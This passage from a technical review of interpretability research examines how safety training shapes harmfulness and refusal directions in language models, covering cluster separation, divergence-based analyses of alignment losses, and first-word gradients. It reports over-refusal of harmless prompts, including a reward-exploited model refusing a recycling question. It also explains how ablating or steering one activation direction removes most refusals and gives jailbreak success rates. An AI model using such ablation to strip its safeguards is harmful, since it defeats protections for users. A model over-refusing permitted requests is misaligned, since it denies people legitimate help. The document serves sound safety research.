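Researchers compute the harmfulness and refusal directions from similar prompts, mainly harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it accepted. The main difference is where they read the activation. For the harmfulness direction, they read it at the end of the request, where the model is about to predict a template marker. For the refusal direction, they read it at the end of the template, where the model is about to predict the first word of its reply. Much of the activation could differ for that reason alone, so the low cosine similarity between the directions is weak evidence that they represent different concepts.

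In GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions depends heavily on the positions at which they are measured. Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.16 between harmfulness at the request and refusal at a later position. When both directions came from the request, using overlapping sets of prompts, the cosine was 0.977. Within the model's written reasoning, it was 0.49. The cosine also changes between layers, and *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

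The choice of prompts can also produce misleading results. Kwon took a cosine of about 0.1 to mean that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm, then withdrew the claim. The prompts came from XSTest, which includes harmless questions with alarming words, and the refusal direction had partly captured those words. When Kwon varied harm and wording separately, Qwen2.5 1.5B refused every harmful request, whether or not it contained alarming words. It refused 59% of harmless requests with such words and 8% of those without them. Refusal depended mainly on harm and secondarily on alarming words.

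Zhao and colleagues have stronger evidence than the cosine against the objection about position. They computed the difference between harmful and harmless requests at several neighbouring tokens, then added each resulting direction in the reply-inversion test. In Qwen2 and Llama 3, the direction from the last token of the request changed the model's judgment most. They added every direction at the same place, so the place of steering cannot explain this result. The experiment supports a special role for that token in representing harm, but it doesn't show that the model represents harm and refusal entirely separately.

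### Whether the model "believes" a request is harmful

Zhao and colleagues call the harmfulness score the model's internal "belief". By their definition, a model believes that a request is harmful if its activations are, on average, closer to the harmful centre than to the harmless one. They set the boundary at zero but acknowledge that the true boundary may lie elsewhere.

The reply-inversion test gives some support for calling the score a belief, because a change along the direction alters what the model says about harm as well as whether it refuses. But a belief that a request is harmful should not depend much on which other harmful requests a researcher chose to average. The score does depend on that choice, since the detector improved after 50 new examples.

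The directions also vary with the type of harm. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. Subtracting this harmfulness direction made the model call every tested request about hate, harassment and violence harmless. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning had this effect on only 32% of the same requests, and subtracting an average over all categories had it on 52%. "Harmfulness direction" is therefore best read as an average over several related representations, some of which affect the model's judgment of a given request much more than others.

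## How alignment training separates harmful from harmless prompts

A base model's activations already differ somewhat between harmful and harmless prompts. After alignment training, the two sets of activations usually form clusters that lie further apart. Researchers have explained this in two ways, one based on how training changes the weights and the other on what the training loss measures. Neither explanation establishes whether the gap between the clusters makes a model refuse.

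### A small change to the weights

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, compared an MLP's weights before safety fine-tuning, W, with its weights afterwards, W + ΔW. They concluded that ΔW is small, barely affects harmless inputs, and moves harmful inputs into the null space of the existing weights.

Jain and colleagues measured the null space of the transpose of a weight matrix W (the matrix with its rows and columns swapped). This space contains the output directions at right angles to everything W can produce. The term "null space" can mislead here because the null space of W itself is the set of inputs x for which Wx = 0. Fine-tuning gives harmful inputs an output component that the old weights could not have given to any input, rather than erasing those inputs.

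A two-by-two example shows both spaces. With a semicolon between rows, let

W = [1 1; 0 0] and ΔW = [0 0; 1 −1].

W turns an input (a, b) into (a + b, 0), and ΔW turns it into (0, a − b). The null space of W consists of the multiples of (1, −1). All of W's outputs lie on the first axis, so the null space of its transpose is the second axis, which contains all of ΔW's outputs.

| Request | Input | Output of W | Output of W + ΔW | Output of W + 2ΔW |
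|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Harmful | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 2) | (2, 4) |
| Harmful, disguised | (1.2, 0.8) | (2, 0) | (2, 0.4) | (2, 0.8) |

Before fine-tuning, the layer gives all three requests the same output, because their inputs differ only by multiples of (1, −1). Fine-tuning moves the harmful request's output along the second axis, leaves the harmless one's unchanged, and barely moves the disguised one's. Jain and colleagues explain jailbreaks in this way, as bringing the input so close to a harmless one that ΔW barely changes the output.

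### Tests in an artificial language and in Llama

Jain and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial language so that they could control what counted as unsafe. Each input combined a task with material to apply it to, and the combination determined whether the input was safe. In English, for example, designing a bomb is unsafe, but designing a bicycle or recounting the history of bombs is safe. Safety training taught the models to answer unsafe inputs with a single "null" token. The researchers compared SFT, DPO and unlearning, which also trains the model against the unwanted answer.

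They measured clustering as an activation's distance from the average unsafe activation minus its distance from the average safe one. In the example above, the harmless request scores 2, the harmful one −2 and the disguised one 1.2. In the trained models, the two groups separated most in the deeper layers, and DPO and unlearning separated them more than SFT did. The researchers averaged activations over the last input token and the start of the output, so part of this gap may reflect the different replies rather than how the model represented the input.

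Their analysis of the weights avoids this problem because it uses only the last input token. In the last two blocks of the network, ΔW's output lay mostly in directions that W could not produce. Ordinary instruction fine-tuning changed the weights in such directions much less. This comparison is better evidence than the first result alone, because the first matrix in an MLP usually produces a longer vector than it receives. In Llama 3 8B, it turns 4,096 numbers into 14,336, so W can reach at most 4,096 of the 14,336 output dimensions, and even a random direction would lie mostly outside its reach. ΔW also had a clear effect on unsafe inputs and almost none on safe ones.

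The researchers then repeated the measurements on Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, using 500 safe and unsafe instructions, and again found separate clusters. But they compared each base model with its finished chat version, which had received both instruction training and safety training, so the Llama results cannot show which kind of training separated the clusters.

Jain and colleagues also tested the causal effect of the weight change ΔW by running models with weights W + αΔW. Raising α from 0 to 1 pushed the clusters apart and mainly changed behaviour on unsafe inputs. Raising it above 1 made the SFT model more robust to jailbreaks without hurting its performance on safe inputs. This may be because, as in the example, doubling ΔW also doubles the small shift of the disguised request. The experiment shows that ΔW affects both the separation and the refusals, but not that the separation causes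 the refusals.

Safety fine-tuning also made the models' outputs less sensitive to small changes in unsafe inputs and more sensitive to changes in safe ones. Jain and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which the desired replies to unsafe inputs hardly vary. They expected lower sensitivity to make attacks harder to find, and attacks did succeed less often against the DPO and unlearning models than against the SFT models.

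Simulated jailbreaks could still succeed. Against one DPO model, the strongest type worked 97.2% of the time and the weakest 31.5%. The researchers analysed only the successful attempts, whose activations resembled those of safe inputs. The resemblance was closer for the stronger types of attack.

Later work on real models complicates this part of the account. Zhao and colleagues used harmfulness scores to show that a jailbroken request can resemble a harmless one at one token and a harmful one at another. Pan and colleagues measured activation shifts direction by direction in Llama 3.1 8B and found several cues, rather than the single transformation in the 2024 account.

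### What the training loss measures

*LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (Haldar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses the training loss rather than the model's weights. It argues that the lowest value of each of several common alignment losses gives an estimate of a divergence between two probability distributions, p₊ and p₋. A divergence measures how different two distributions are, and it is zero when they are identical. The distribution p₊ covers prompts paired with desired replies, and p₋ covers prompts paired with undesired replies. For harmful prompts, the desired replies are refusals and the undesired ones are harmful answers.

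The clearest case is KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), which trains on single replies labelled desired or undesired. It gives each reply y to a prompt x a reward that depends on how much likelier the reply has become since training began:

r(x, y) = β ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

where π is the model being trained, π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, and β sets the scale. With σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, the loss is

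L = E₊[1 − σ(r − z₀)] + E₋[1 − σ(z₀ − r)].

E₊ and E₋ are averages over desired and undesired replies, and z₀ is a reference level for the reward. Now write s for σ(r − z₀). Since 1 − σ(−u) = σ(u), the second term is simply E₋[s], and

L = 1 − (E₊[s] − E₋[s]) = 1 − Σ s(x, y) · (p₊(x, y) − p₋(x, y)).

To make L as small as possible, s should be 1 wherever a reply is more common among the desired replies and 0 wherever it is more common among the undesired ones. The sum then adds up all the positive differences between the two distributions. That total is the total variation distance, TV = ½ Σ |p₊ − p₋|, so

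lowest possible L = 1 − TV.

Suppose one harmful prompt has two possible replies, and 90% of the desired examples are refusals, compared with 20% of the undesired ones. TV is then 0.7. Before training, every reward is zero, s is 0.5 and the loss is 1. A model that scored both replies perfectly would reduce the loss to 0.3.

No model can go below 1 − TV, and a real model may not reach that bound. For s to reach 1, the reward would have to grow without limit, but a reply that starts with a probability of 0.1 can become at most ten times as likely. With β = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, its reward cannexceed 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23. Since z₀ is never negative, s stays below 0.56. This limit is looser for long replies because they start with much smaller probabilities, but the exact equality assumes that the model can give any reply any score.

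The other objectives correspond to different divergences:

| Objective | Divergence | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| KTO | total variation | 1 − TV |
| BCO (binary classifier optimisation) | Jensen–Shannon (JS) | ln 4 − 2 JS |
| KLDO (KL-divergence optimiser) | Kullback–Leibler (KL) | −KL |
| DPO | no standard divergence | bounded below by a negative multiple of TV |

The KL divergence is the average of ln(p₊ / p₋) over desired replies. The Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the KL divergences of p₊ and p₋ from an equal mixture of the two.

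The result for DPO is much weaker than the rest. Its loss is never negative, so a lower bound of zero or less adds no information. Haldar and colleagues therefore studied DPO by simulation. They moved two bell curves apart and computed a divergence based on the DPO loss, which levelled off sooner than the other methods' divergences. From this they predicted that DPO would separate prompts less well. They extended the prediction to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which in theory has the same optimum as DPO.

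They designed KLDO because none of the existing objectives estimated the KL divergence, which in the simulation was the most sensitive to large differences between distributions. Its loss is

L = −E₊[r] + ln E₋[e^r].

The second term is hard to optimise in small batches because the logarithm of an average over a few examples gives a biased gradient. KLDO reduces this bias by keeping a running average across batches.

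### From replies to clusters

The divergence in these results measures how much desired replies differ from undesired ones in the training data. It would be the same even if the model represented harmful and harmless prompts identically, so Haldar and colleagues need further assumptions to conclude that the prompts form separate clusters.

They assume that training reaches its optimum, and that the trained model then has the form

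π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · h(p₊(y|x) / p₋(y|x)),

where h is a function that never decreases and isn't constant. They call this alignment consistency. It means that training favours replies that are relatively more common among the desired examples. For BCO and KLDO, h raises the ratio to the power 1/β. With β = 0.1, a reply that is twice as common among desired examples has its original probability multiplied by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The paper derives this form for KTO, BCO and KLDO, but only conjectures that DPO has the same property.

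The desired replies in the data must also be refusals for harmful prompts and answers for harmless ones. Under these assumptions, a classifier based on the model's reply probabilities provably labels every prompt correctly as safe or harmful. Its confidence is at least as high when the undesired replies to harmless prompts are refusals as when they are worse answers.

The theorem is weaker than it sounds because its classifier requires the true label of the prompt it is meant to classify. The classifier averages over refusal-like replies if the prompt is harmful and answer-like replies if it is safe, so the label determines which replies to use. The theorem also concerns the probabilities of replies, not activations.

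A simpler reason to expect some separation is that, as with SFT, the template tokens are the same before every reply. A model can therefore refuse some prompts and answer others only if its activations at those tokens differ. This holds for any training method that produces selective refusal, but it doesn't determine how large the gap will be or whether earlier layers will have one.

### Measured distances

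Haldar and colleagues trained five models with each of the four objectives, using 628 harmful and 628 harmless prompts. They then measured how far apart the two groups were in the last layer using the Bhattacharyya distance, which is −ln of the overlap between two distributions. For two bell curves with means μ₁ and μ₂ and the same standard deviation σ, it equals (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (8σ²), so the distance is 2 when the means are four standard deviations apart.

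Each cell below gives the distance, then the attack success rate on AdvBench for the trained models. The researchers omitted attack rates for the base models, which only continue text.

| Model | Base | DPO | KTO | BCO | KLDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.10 | 2.91 (6.2%) | 3.71 (13.3%) | 6.50 (4.7%) | 5.75 (10.8%) |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.01 | 3.67 (21.2%) | 4.06 (3.3%) | 3.43 (0.0%) | 4.42 (8.1%) |
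| Gemma 2 2B | 1.14 | 1.20 (5.0%) | 1.76 (4.2%) | 2.91 (1.7%) | 10.13 (2.9%) |
| Mistral 7B | 2.10 | 2.02 (87.7%) | 5.01 (40.4%) | 8.94 (3.1%) | 5.98 (1.9%) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 1.17 | 4.10 (4.6%) | 4.25 (1.0%) | 11.77 (0.6%) | 9.19 (0.2%) |

Training increased the distance in nineteen of the twenty cases. The exception is Mistral with DPO, and its starting value is doubtful because the paper reports the same distance and clustering score for Mistral and Llama 3.2 before training. DPO produced the smallest distance in four of the five models, as the simulation predicted. BCO produced the largest distance in three models and KLDO in the other two. But models trained with KLDO often gave better replies to ordinary questions than those trained with BCO. On Gemma, GPT-4o preferred the KLDO replies about 87% of the time.

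Distance and robustness are only loosely related. In Llama 2, BCO gave the smallest distance of the four objectives, yet it stopped every attack. Haldar and colleagues report a correlation of −0.44 between distance and attack success (p = 0.027). But the table contains only twenty pairs of values, and this correlation would give a p-value of about 0.05 if they were independent. The pairs are not independent, because each model contributes four of them.

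The prediction about training data was better supported. The test trained Llama 3.2 1B on two versions of the data that differed only in the replies to harmless prompts. In one, the undesired reply was a slightly worse answer. In the other, it was "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request", which was also the desired reply to every harmful prompt. Using refusals as the undesired replies increased the distance by 15% for DPO, 27% for KTO, 133% for BCO and 127% for KLDO, and cut attack success by 30% to 59%. A model trained this way has to produce one fixed sentence for half of the prompts and avoid it for the rest, so training strongly favours separating the two groups.

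### Training on the model's own replies

All four objectives train the model on replies that somebody else has written and labelled. In on-policy training, the model learns from its own replies, which a reward model scores. *f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) extends the divergence theory to this case. In its new on-policy objectives, one distribution consists of replies that score above the model's average for the same prompt, and the other consists of replies that score below it. These objectives require the model to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones only if the reward model scores refusals higher for harmful prompts and answers higher for harmless ones.

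In Qwen2.5 7B, on-policy training generally separated harmful from harmless prompts less than training on labelled replies did. The Bhattacharyya distance between the two groups was 2.48 before training. It rose to between 4.02 and 6.44 after on-policy training, depending on the objective, and to between 5.77 and 17.33 after training on labelled replies.

The two kinds of method differ in their training signal as well as in where the replies come from. The labelled data contained explicit refusals of harmful prompts, while the on-policy methods had only the scores of a reward model trained on general preferences. Hybrid objectives, which used both sources equally, reached distances between 9.74 and 18.04. A model can therefore learn to separate the prompts when it trains partly on its own replies, and the weaker training signal is the more likely reason for the smaller distances under on-policy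 methods.

The reward model was also easy to exploit. After training with GRPO, a standard on-policy method, Qwen2.5 1.5B refused to explain how recycling could reduce a carbon footprint. A model can refuse every prompt without representing harmful and harmless ones differently, so a small gap can accompany a very high refusal rate.

Separation again did not predict which 7B models were more robust. Adversarial-suffix attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time against an on-policy model with a separation distance of 6.31, but 22.1% of the time against a model trained on labelled replies, which had a larger distance of 8.29.

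### Separable prompts and refused prompts

The separation between harmful and harmless prompts does not seem to explain refusal. In the 2025 measurements, Gemma 2 2B had a distance of 1.20 after DPO and resisted 95% of attacks, while the base versions of three other models, which had no training to refuse, had distances of 2 or more. Distances may not be fully comparable across models, but it is hard to see how a gap could cause refusals in one model and be larger in others that had not learned to refuse.

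Differences between layers also support the conclusion of Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026) that separation alone cannot explain refusal. *Question, Then Affirm* reports that, in Qwen3.5-VL-27B, activations at layer 1 of 64 were enough to distinguish three wordings of the same statements, but activations predicted refusal with an AUC above 0.95 only from layer 31. Through layer 24, replacing the last two tokens' activations for one wording with those for another had almost no effect on the first word of the reply. Information about the original wording could still reach later layers from earlier tokens, so this doesn't prove that the early differences are irrelevant.

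In *SKIN-DEEP*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared each of 21 chat models with its base version to find directions along which activations varied much more after alignment. They then measured how many standard deviations apart harmful and harmless prompts lay along those directions. With chat formatting, the gap was largest at layer 12 or later in seven of the eight models they tested, but at layer 1 of 32 in one Mistral-based model. Lee and colleagues warn that such an early maximum may reflect the format of the input rather than anything the model uses to refuse.

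They also removed several candidate directions at the layer with the largest gap. The direction that best separated the prompts was not always the one that affected refusal. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the direction found by comparison with the base model left the refusal rate for harmful requests roughly unchanged (17%, compared with 14% before), while removing the direction of greatest overall variation reduced it to 2%. In Gemma 2 9B, a probe could separate harmful from harmless prompts with about 93% accuracy, but none of the removals detectably changed the refusal rate of 96%.

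### What defenders of the clustering account can answer

A defender of the clustering account can point out that separating three wordings at layer 1 is unsurprising, because the words differ. The account concerns harmful and harmless prompts, especially the additional gap between them that alignment training creates. Jain and colleagues found that gap mainly in the deeper layers, which is consistent with refusal becoming predictable in later layers.

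The gap also appears on prompts that weren't used to find the directions, so it isn't just a result of fitting them to a particular set. In fourteen models, Lee and colleagues found directions using half of their prompts and tested them on the other half. The smallest separation on the new prompts was 1.69 standard deviations, and results on the two halves were similar. In the four models they studied most closely, the groups also remained separate after every activation was scaled to the same length, so the gap doesn't come from length alone.

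The best evidence on whether the distance between the harmful and harmless clusters affects behaviour comes from experiments that intervene on it. Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction runs from the centre of the harmless cluster to the centre of the harmful one, so their steering and ablation results would be hard to explain if the distance had no effect. Lee and colleagues' ablations partly support this. In four of their six models, removing at least one direction lowered refusal, while removing a random direction hardly changed it.

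Their failure with Gemma may also be due more to the test than to the model. They edited only one layer, and Coalson and Hong weakened the same model's refusals by ablating a difference-in-means direction.

These answers support a narrower claim than the cluster plots suggest. Part of the gap between harmful and harmless prompts affects refusal, but the gap also includes differences in topic, wording and format that may never affect it. A distance that counts all of these differences equally is therefore a poor guide to how reliably a model refuses.

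## Why training leaves refusal in few dimensions

In many chat models, removing a single direction from the activations stops most refusals. The training loss doesn't require refusal to be this concentrated. It rewards refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones, which forces the activations for the two to differ, but the difference could span many directions. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) traces the concentration to the wording of the training data. Refusals tend to open with the same word, so training on them pushes the activations of very different harmful prompts in the same direction.

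### The push from the first word

The SFT loss on the first token of a refusal is −log p(r), where r is that token and p(r) is the probability the model gives it. The model scores every token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of the final activation h with that token's output vector and adding a constant. Differentiating the loss with respect to h gives

g = W(p − e_r) = Wp − w_r.

Here W contains the output vectors of all tokens, p lists their current probabilities, e_r is a list with a 1 for token r and 0 everywhere else, and w_r is the output vector of r. Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes h in the direction w_r − Wp, towards the output vector of the refusal's first token and away from the probability-weighted average of all output vectors.

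Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with output vectors (1, 0) for "I", (0, 1) for "Sure" and (0, −1) for "The". The refusals to two harmful prompts both begin with "I", a token to which the untrained model gives almost no probability. It splits its probability 60/40 between "Sure" and "The" on the first prompt and 40/60 on the second. The pushes are then about (1, −0.2) and (1, 0.2), and their stable rank is 2.08 / 2, or 1.04. If the model instead put all its probability on "Sure" for one prompt and on "The" for the other, the pushes would be (1, −1) and (1, 1), which are perpendicular and have a stable rank of 2. A shared opening therefore produces one dominant direction only if the model's predictions don't differ too much between prompts.

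If this account is right, the refusal direction at the last layer should favour one opening word. Kazei's results for Qwen3-1.7B fit this prediction. Nearly all of the model's refusals began with "As", and its refusal probe pointed towards forms of that word.

### Counting the openings

To measure how concentrated the openings are, Labunets uses a matrix with one row per prompt and one column per token, in which a 1 marks the first token of each refusal. No row has two 1s, so the columns are perpendicular. The squared length of a column is the number of refusals that start with its token, and these counts are the squared singular values. They add up to the number of prompts, N, so

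stable rank = N / (count of the commonest opening) = 1 / (share of the commonest opening).

If the refusals to 80 prompts all begin alike, the stable rank is 80/80, or 1. If 60 refusals share one opening and 20 share another, it is 80/60, or 1.33. If there are four groups of 20, each with its own opening, it is 80/20, or 4. For a given number of prompts, the stable rank depends only on how many refusals share the most common opening, so it would stay at 1.33 in the second case even if the 20 refusals in the smaller group all began differently. A few unusual refusals in a large dataset would hardly change it.

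This lemma describes the training targets, but the network can reduce or increase the number of directions. If "I" and "Sorry" have similar output vectors, these two openings push activations in almost the same direction. Differences in the model's predictions can add directions, as in the example with "Sure" and "The".

The push also has to reach the layers where ablation works. In OLMo 2 1B, the 16-layer model that Labunets studied, the most effective refusal directions come from layers 7 to 10. If a single linear map carried every prompt's gradient back from each layer to the one before, the stable rank could change by a factor of at most κ² per layer, where κ is the ratio of the map's largest stretch to its smallest. This bound is of little practical help because even a κ of 2 allows a factor of 4 per layer and about 65,000 over eight layers, and because the map in a real transformer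 differs from prompt to prompt.

Labunets measured the gradients for 80 fixed harmful prompts, without training the model. The prompts were paired with short refusals drawn from pools of 1 to 16 different first tokens. Using more first tokens raised the stable rank of the gradients from layer 15 back to layer 7, and the value at layer 7 was always 1.9 to 2.5 times the value at layer 15. In this model, at least, the gradients still reflect the variety of first tokens when they reach the middle layers.

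### Predicted and observed directions

Labunets looked for the training stage at which the refusal direction appears, using the checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B that the Allen Institute for AI published after pretraining, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. On 60 AdvBench prompts, the base model rarely refused, and ablating its difference-in-means vector had almost no effect. After SFT, the model refused nearly every prompt, and ablation removed some refusals. The direction stayed much the same through the later stages, but ablating it removed far more refusals after DPO than after SFT.

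The result for the base model is weak evidence that it has no refusal direction, because ablation cannot remove refusals that a model doesn't make. The change after SFT is harder to explain by geometry alone, because the direction, its length and the stable rank were all similar before and after DPO, but the models' dependence on the direction differed greatly. The checkpoints also differ in their data and number of updates, so Labunets doesn't attribute the change to DPO itself.

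Training changes activations only by changing weights, so the gradient on an activation describes a hypothetical movement. To measure the actual movement, Labunets took one tiny training step on each prompt, recorded how the prompt's activation moved, and restored the weights before the next prompt. Steps towards a refusal moved activations along the refusal direction, most clearly at layer 7. Steps towards the ablated model's replies, or towards random English words, moved them in the opposite direction.

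Labunets compared these movements with the observed displacements of harmful prompts' activations from the average harmless one. Both had stable ranks of about 1 to 3, out of a possible 60 for 60 prompts.

The directions matched less closely. At layer 7, the main axis of the movements had an average cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction. A random direction in this model's 2,048 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the match was well above chance but far from complete. The smaller directions also overlapped only partly. At the last layer, the overlap was greater for refusals than for other replies on every dataset. At layer 7, where ablation works, the overlap depended more on the choice of prompts than on whether the reply was a refusal.

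Labunets took these training steps from the finished chat model, which already had a refusal direction. A further step towards refusal would probably use that direction regardless of how it arose, so the match doesn't show that first-word gradients created it. Repeating the measurement on the base model would test this more directly. Stable rank will also be low whenever the harmful prompts lie far from the harmless average and close to one another, because one direction then dominates their displacements, whatever produced the gap.

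### Training on more varied refusals

If shared openings concentrate refusal in few dimensions, more varied openings should make refusal harder to ablate. Labunets first tested this without training, by choosing sets of 80 harmful prompts whose refusals in the dataset had between 1 and 16 different first tokens. Sets with more openings had higher stable ranks, and ablation removed slightly fewer refusals. But the openings of the model's own replies varied much less than those in the dataset, and prompts with different refusals may also differ in topic, which could explain the result just as well.

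A fine-tuning experiment avoids this problem by keeping the prompts fixed. Labunets paired 40 harmless chemistry prompts with refusals that had 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings in balanced numbers, and fine-tuned a copy of the chat model on each version. Labunets then compared the copies at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the prompts. More openings led to a higher stable rank, especially in the middle and late layers, and ablation removed fewer refusals. In two copies that Labunets followed through training, the largest drop in refusal rate under ablation was 55 percentage points with eight openings and 37.5 with sixteen.

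This is the best evidence for the account, because only the replies differed between the copies. But the refusals differed in more than their first words, so the rest of each phrase may have contributed. The length of training mattered too, since ablation worked best soon after a copy had learned to refuse and had less effect as training continued on the same data.

All these results come from a single-author preprint about one model with roughly a billion parameters. The derivation covers only SFT and only the first token. Each attack removed a single difference-in-means vector, and Labunets tested it on the same prompts used to compute that vector. Resistance to these attacks may not extend to optimised directions, one of which still removed some refusals from Coalson and Hong's fail-closed Llama 3 8B.

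### What a base model passes on

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, asked whether a refusal direction from a base model still works after training. They used the Llama 3.1 8B base model, Meta's finished Instruct version, and Tülu 3 SFT, a separate model trained from the same base with only SFT. The table gives the share of 100 harmful prompts that each model refused.

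| Model | No edit | Own direction ablated | SFT direction ablated | Base direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 21% | 17% | – | 17% |
| SFT | 99% | 79% | 79% | 99% |
| Instruct | 98% | 1% | 36% | 95% |

The base direction removed almost no refusals from either trained model. Adding it made the SFT model refuse 85% of harmless prompts, but the Instruct model only 8%. The base direction also had a low cosine similarity with the trained models' directions. The low similarity may come partly from the method, since Du and colleagues chose the most effective vector for each model, and the best layer or token may differ between models.

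Unlike the refusal direction, the direction that separates true statements from false ones was very similar in all three models. A truth probe from the base model classified the trained models' activations about as accurately as their own probes did, differing by less than four percentage points. Du and colleagues conclude that the representation of truth comes from pretraining and that later training changes the representation of refusal.

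This is compatible with the OLMo results. Ablation had little effect on either base model, although Llama's refused a fifth of harmful prompts and OLMo's refused hardly any. Adding the base direction made Llama's base model refuse 59% of harmless prompts. Labunets tested only ablation, so OLMo's base model might also have a direction that can cause refusals.

Both studies also found refusal harder to ablate in SFT models than in models with further training. In Llama, ablating the SFT model's direction removed most of the Instruct model's refusals but only about a fifth of the SFT model's own. Since the same vector worked well in the Instruct model, the SFT model must have been able to refuse without it. If the SFT model's training data had more varied refusals than Meta's, the first-word account could explain why, but Du and colleagues didn't compare the refusals' openings.

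### Three training methods on the same base models

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three versions of each of the base models of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. The first used ordinary SFT, the second used SFT on replies that first reason about whether the request is harmful, and the third used ORPO.

The comparison holds the data fixed only between the two SFT methods, although the paper describes the whole comparison that way. Those two methods used 16,000 harmless prompts from Alpaca and 4,000 from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. ORPO needs pairs of replies, so it was trained on 11,179 prompts matched to BeaverTails instead. Differences between ORPO and the other methods may therefore come from the data as well as the loss.

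In all three models, training moved the refusal direction away from the base model's, and each method produced a different direction. This is consistent with the stability that Labunets found, because OLMo's checkpoints are successive stages of one model and each starts with the previous stage's direction, whereas Nguyen and colleagues trained every version separately.

The SFT and ORPO directions resembled each other more than either resembled the direction from reasoning SFT, which is unsurprising because ORPO's loss contains the whole SFT loss. Nguyen and colleagues also measured the length of each difference-in-means vector relative to the average activation at its layer. In Llama and Qwen, this relative length peaked in later-middle layers (roughly 22 to 30) after SFT and ORPO, but rose only gradually after reasoning SFT.

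The first-word account may explain this. After reasoning SFT, Gemma and Qwen start their replies to both harmful and harmless prompts with a marker that opens a reasoning section. The first target token is then the same for both groups, so the loss on that token doesn't train the model to separate them just before the reply. The model needs to separate them later, as it writes its reasoning and then its answer. This explanation fits Llama less well. Its reasoning-trained version sometimes refuses a direct harmful request immediately, without a reasoning section, but its refusal direction shows the same gradual rise.

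### Safety scores and circuits

The table shows how often attacks from WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT succeeded, and how often the models refused harmless XSTest prompts that resemble harmful ones.

| Model | Training | WildJailbreak success | StrongREJECT success | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | base | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| | SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| | reasoning SFT | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
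| | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | base | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| | SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| | reasoning SFT | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | base | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| | SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| | reasoning SFT | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

ORPO had the lowest attack success in every case, although its lead over reasoning SFT on StrongREJECT in Qwen is within the margin of error. According to an appendix to the paper, reasoning SFT reduced attack success the most, but that is inconsistent with these figures. All three models refused fewer harmless prompts after reasoning SFT than after ordinary SFT, and Gemma refused almost none.

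Nguyen and colleagues used activation patching to find the components responsible for these refusals. They ran a model on a harmful prompt, replaced one component's output with its output on a harmless prompt, and measured how far the model's preference for refusing moved towards its harmless value. A score of 1 means that the replacement moved the preference all the way to that value, and a negative score means that the component had been suppressing refusal.

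After SFT in Llama, one attention head in layer 30 had the largest effect and suppressed refusal (−0.33). After reasoning SFT, the MLP in layer 31 dominated and promoted refusal (+0.90). After ORPO, the effects were spread over several MLPs. In Gemma, all the tested components had similar, moderate effects after both SFT and ORPO, while one late MLP had a large negative effect after reasoning SFT (−0.44). In Qwen, MLPs dominated after all three kinds of training, and the strongest one after reasoning SFT also suppressed refusal (−0.36).

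Nguyen and colleagues conclude that reasoning SFT produces its own kind of circuit in all three models, but the evidence that the models share one kind is thin. A late MLP dominates in each model, but it promotes refusal in Llama and suppresses it in Gemma and Qwen, and MLPs also dominate in Qwen under the other training methods. The search covered only the five layers with the largest effects in each model. For the reasoning versions of Gemma and Qwen, the researchers had to remove the reasoning section before classifying replies as refusals, so a patch in those versions may not act on the same step of the process as in the others.

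### The claimed trilemma

From these results, Nguyen and colleagues propose three goals for safety training: refusal should not depend on a few components, steering towards safety should not damage general ability, and small local edits should be able to correct mistakes. None of their nine trained models met all three goals, which they call an alignment trilemma.

Steering whole layers in Gemma came closest. In the reasoning-trained version, adding the refusal direction at layers 22 to 26 cut attack success on WildJailbreak from 36.0% to 17.2%, while accuracy on 200 MMLU questions hardly changed. In the ORPO version, steering away from refusal reduced refusals of harmless prompts from 31.6% to 20.4% and raised attack success by less than one percentage point. Steering a single attention head in that model slightly increased refusals of harmless prompts, from 30.8% to 33.2%.

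In Llama, steering quickly destroyed general ability. The SFT model's MMLU accuracy fell from 35.5% to zero. But random guessing on four-option questions would give about 25%, so the model had little ability to lose before steering.

The results show a trade-off in nine models but don't show that the three goals conflict in principle. The paper sets no threshold for meeting each goal. It also counts refusals of harmless prompts by Gemma's ORPO version as a failure to separate safety from ability, although steering left that version's MMLU score intact. By the paper's own definitions, that model's clearest failure is that it cannot be corrected by editing one component.

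### Safety training a few tokens deep

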